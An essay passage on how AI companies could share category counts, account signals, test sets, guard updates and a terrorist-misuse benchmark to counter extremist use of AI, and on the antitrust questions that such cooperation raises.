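Categories are the easiest thing to share. Heath notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in the safety reports he examined, so their results can't easily be compared. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, want safety work to match more closely how extremists use AI. Common definitions and a quarterly count for each category would help with both. For example, if five companies reported a sudden rise in requests to translate propaganda, a sixth could test its guard on such requests without seeing any users' conversations.

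Account signals can be more directly useful, as Lantern has shown, but they are much more intrusive, so they seem best suited to serious cases that a person has confirmed. Suppose one company shares identifiers from 10,000 banned accounts and another finds that 500 of them match its own users. The second company can review those 500 accounts instead of searching millions. If 5 per cent of the leads are wrong, automatic bans would punish 25 innocent people for another company's mistake, whereas a careful review would clear them.

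Test sets avoid several of the difficulties. A developer can run them on any model to find what a guard misses, and they needn't contain users' words. The Frontier Model Forum already produces some, and GIFCT wants its members to develop scenarios together. Realistic tests may require real propaganda. GIFCT's *News & Updates* mentions a restricted-access repository of extremist documents, so there is at least some precedent for sharing such material with vetted people.

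Companies could also share updates to their guards. If both guards follow written policies, one company can send the other a new policy paragraph. Otherwise, it could send training examples. Sangfor's system already generates artificial examples from real ones, and sharing the artificial ones would expose less about customers than sharing the originals. Someone would still have to check that no artificial example repeated a customer's words too closely.

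Some updates are expensive enough that companies have a strong reason to build them once and share them. The Tech Coalition and one of its members built a classifier to recognise adults grooming children in Korean-language conversations. This required labels for 50,000 conversations, with more than four million lines, which another member's software translated from English. Early results are promising, although the builders found cultural nuances difficult to capture. One drawback of sharing a guard is that if anybody can download it, people who want to get past it can practise on their own computers.

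Open tools are useful to companies that have no guard to update. A company can use Coop, ROOST's free review tool, without revealing anything about its users to other companies, but it does need reviewers. Help with basics such as hash matching and human review is probably more useful to a very small developer than confidential warnings.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

On 2 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism announced a Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a common test of how AI models handle terrorist misuse. Heath knew of only two earlier public tests on the subject, both academic and run only once. If an independent organisation ran a benchmark regularly, companies could compare safeguards without exchanging jailbreaks or user data. The results would also show whether a new model handled such misuse worse than the previous one.

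The test would also need harmless requests, such as a moderator asking what a slogan means, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. If one company's model gave harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 requests and another's to 40, the gap could easily be due to chance. The organisers should keep some of the requests secret and replace them from time to time, because developers may otherwise train their models on the test. For input guards, the test should include pictures, sound and video as well as text.

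Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could adopt a common benchmark quickly. But the companies would then be setting the standard for their own products without government oversight, which is a good reason to leave the test to someone else.

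### The antitrust question

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and AI companies have recently become more exposed to it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might reasonably worry about any safety meeting with competitors, even one about jailbreaks.

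Some people want Congress to remove the uncertainty. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Senators have also tried to add an exemption to defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has been hostile to the companies' own request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, calling it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). It suspects that large companies would use safety as an excuse to keep out smaller ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

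The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would be useful, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because regulators can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

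The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which directly limit what customers can buy. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't limit competition in that way, so the case for an exemption is presumably even weaker here. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared information since 2025 under rules designed to comply with antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

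A scheme could still cause trouble if it went beyond exchanging warnings, for example if competitors agreed to ban the same customers or used account signals to learn who was buying from whom. GIFCT and Lantern let each company decide what to do with a match or a signal, and an AI scheme should probably do the same. It should also admit small developers on fair terms, since an exchange limited to the largest companies would give them better safeguards than their competitors could get.

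The Department of Justice and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They could use the update to say which kinds of sharing they consider safe. A worked example about jailbreaks, test sets and account signals would answer most of the questions a small AI company's lawyer is likely to ask.
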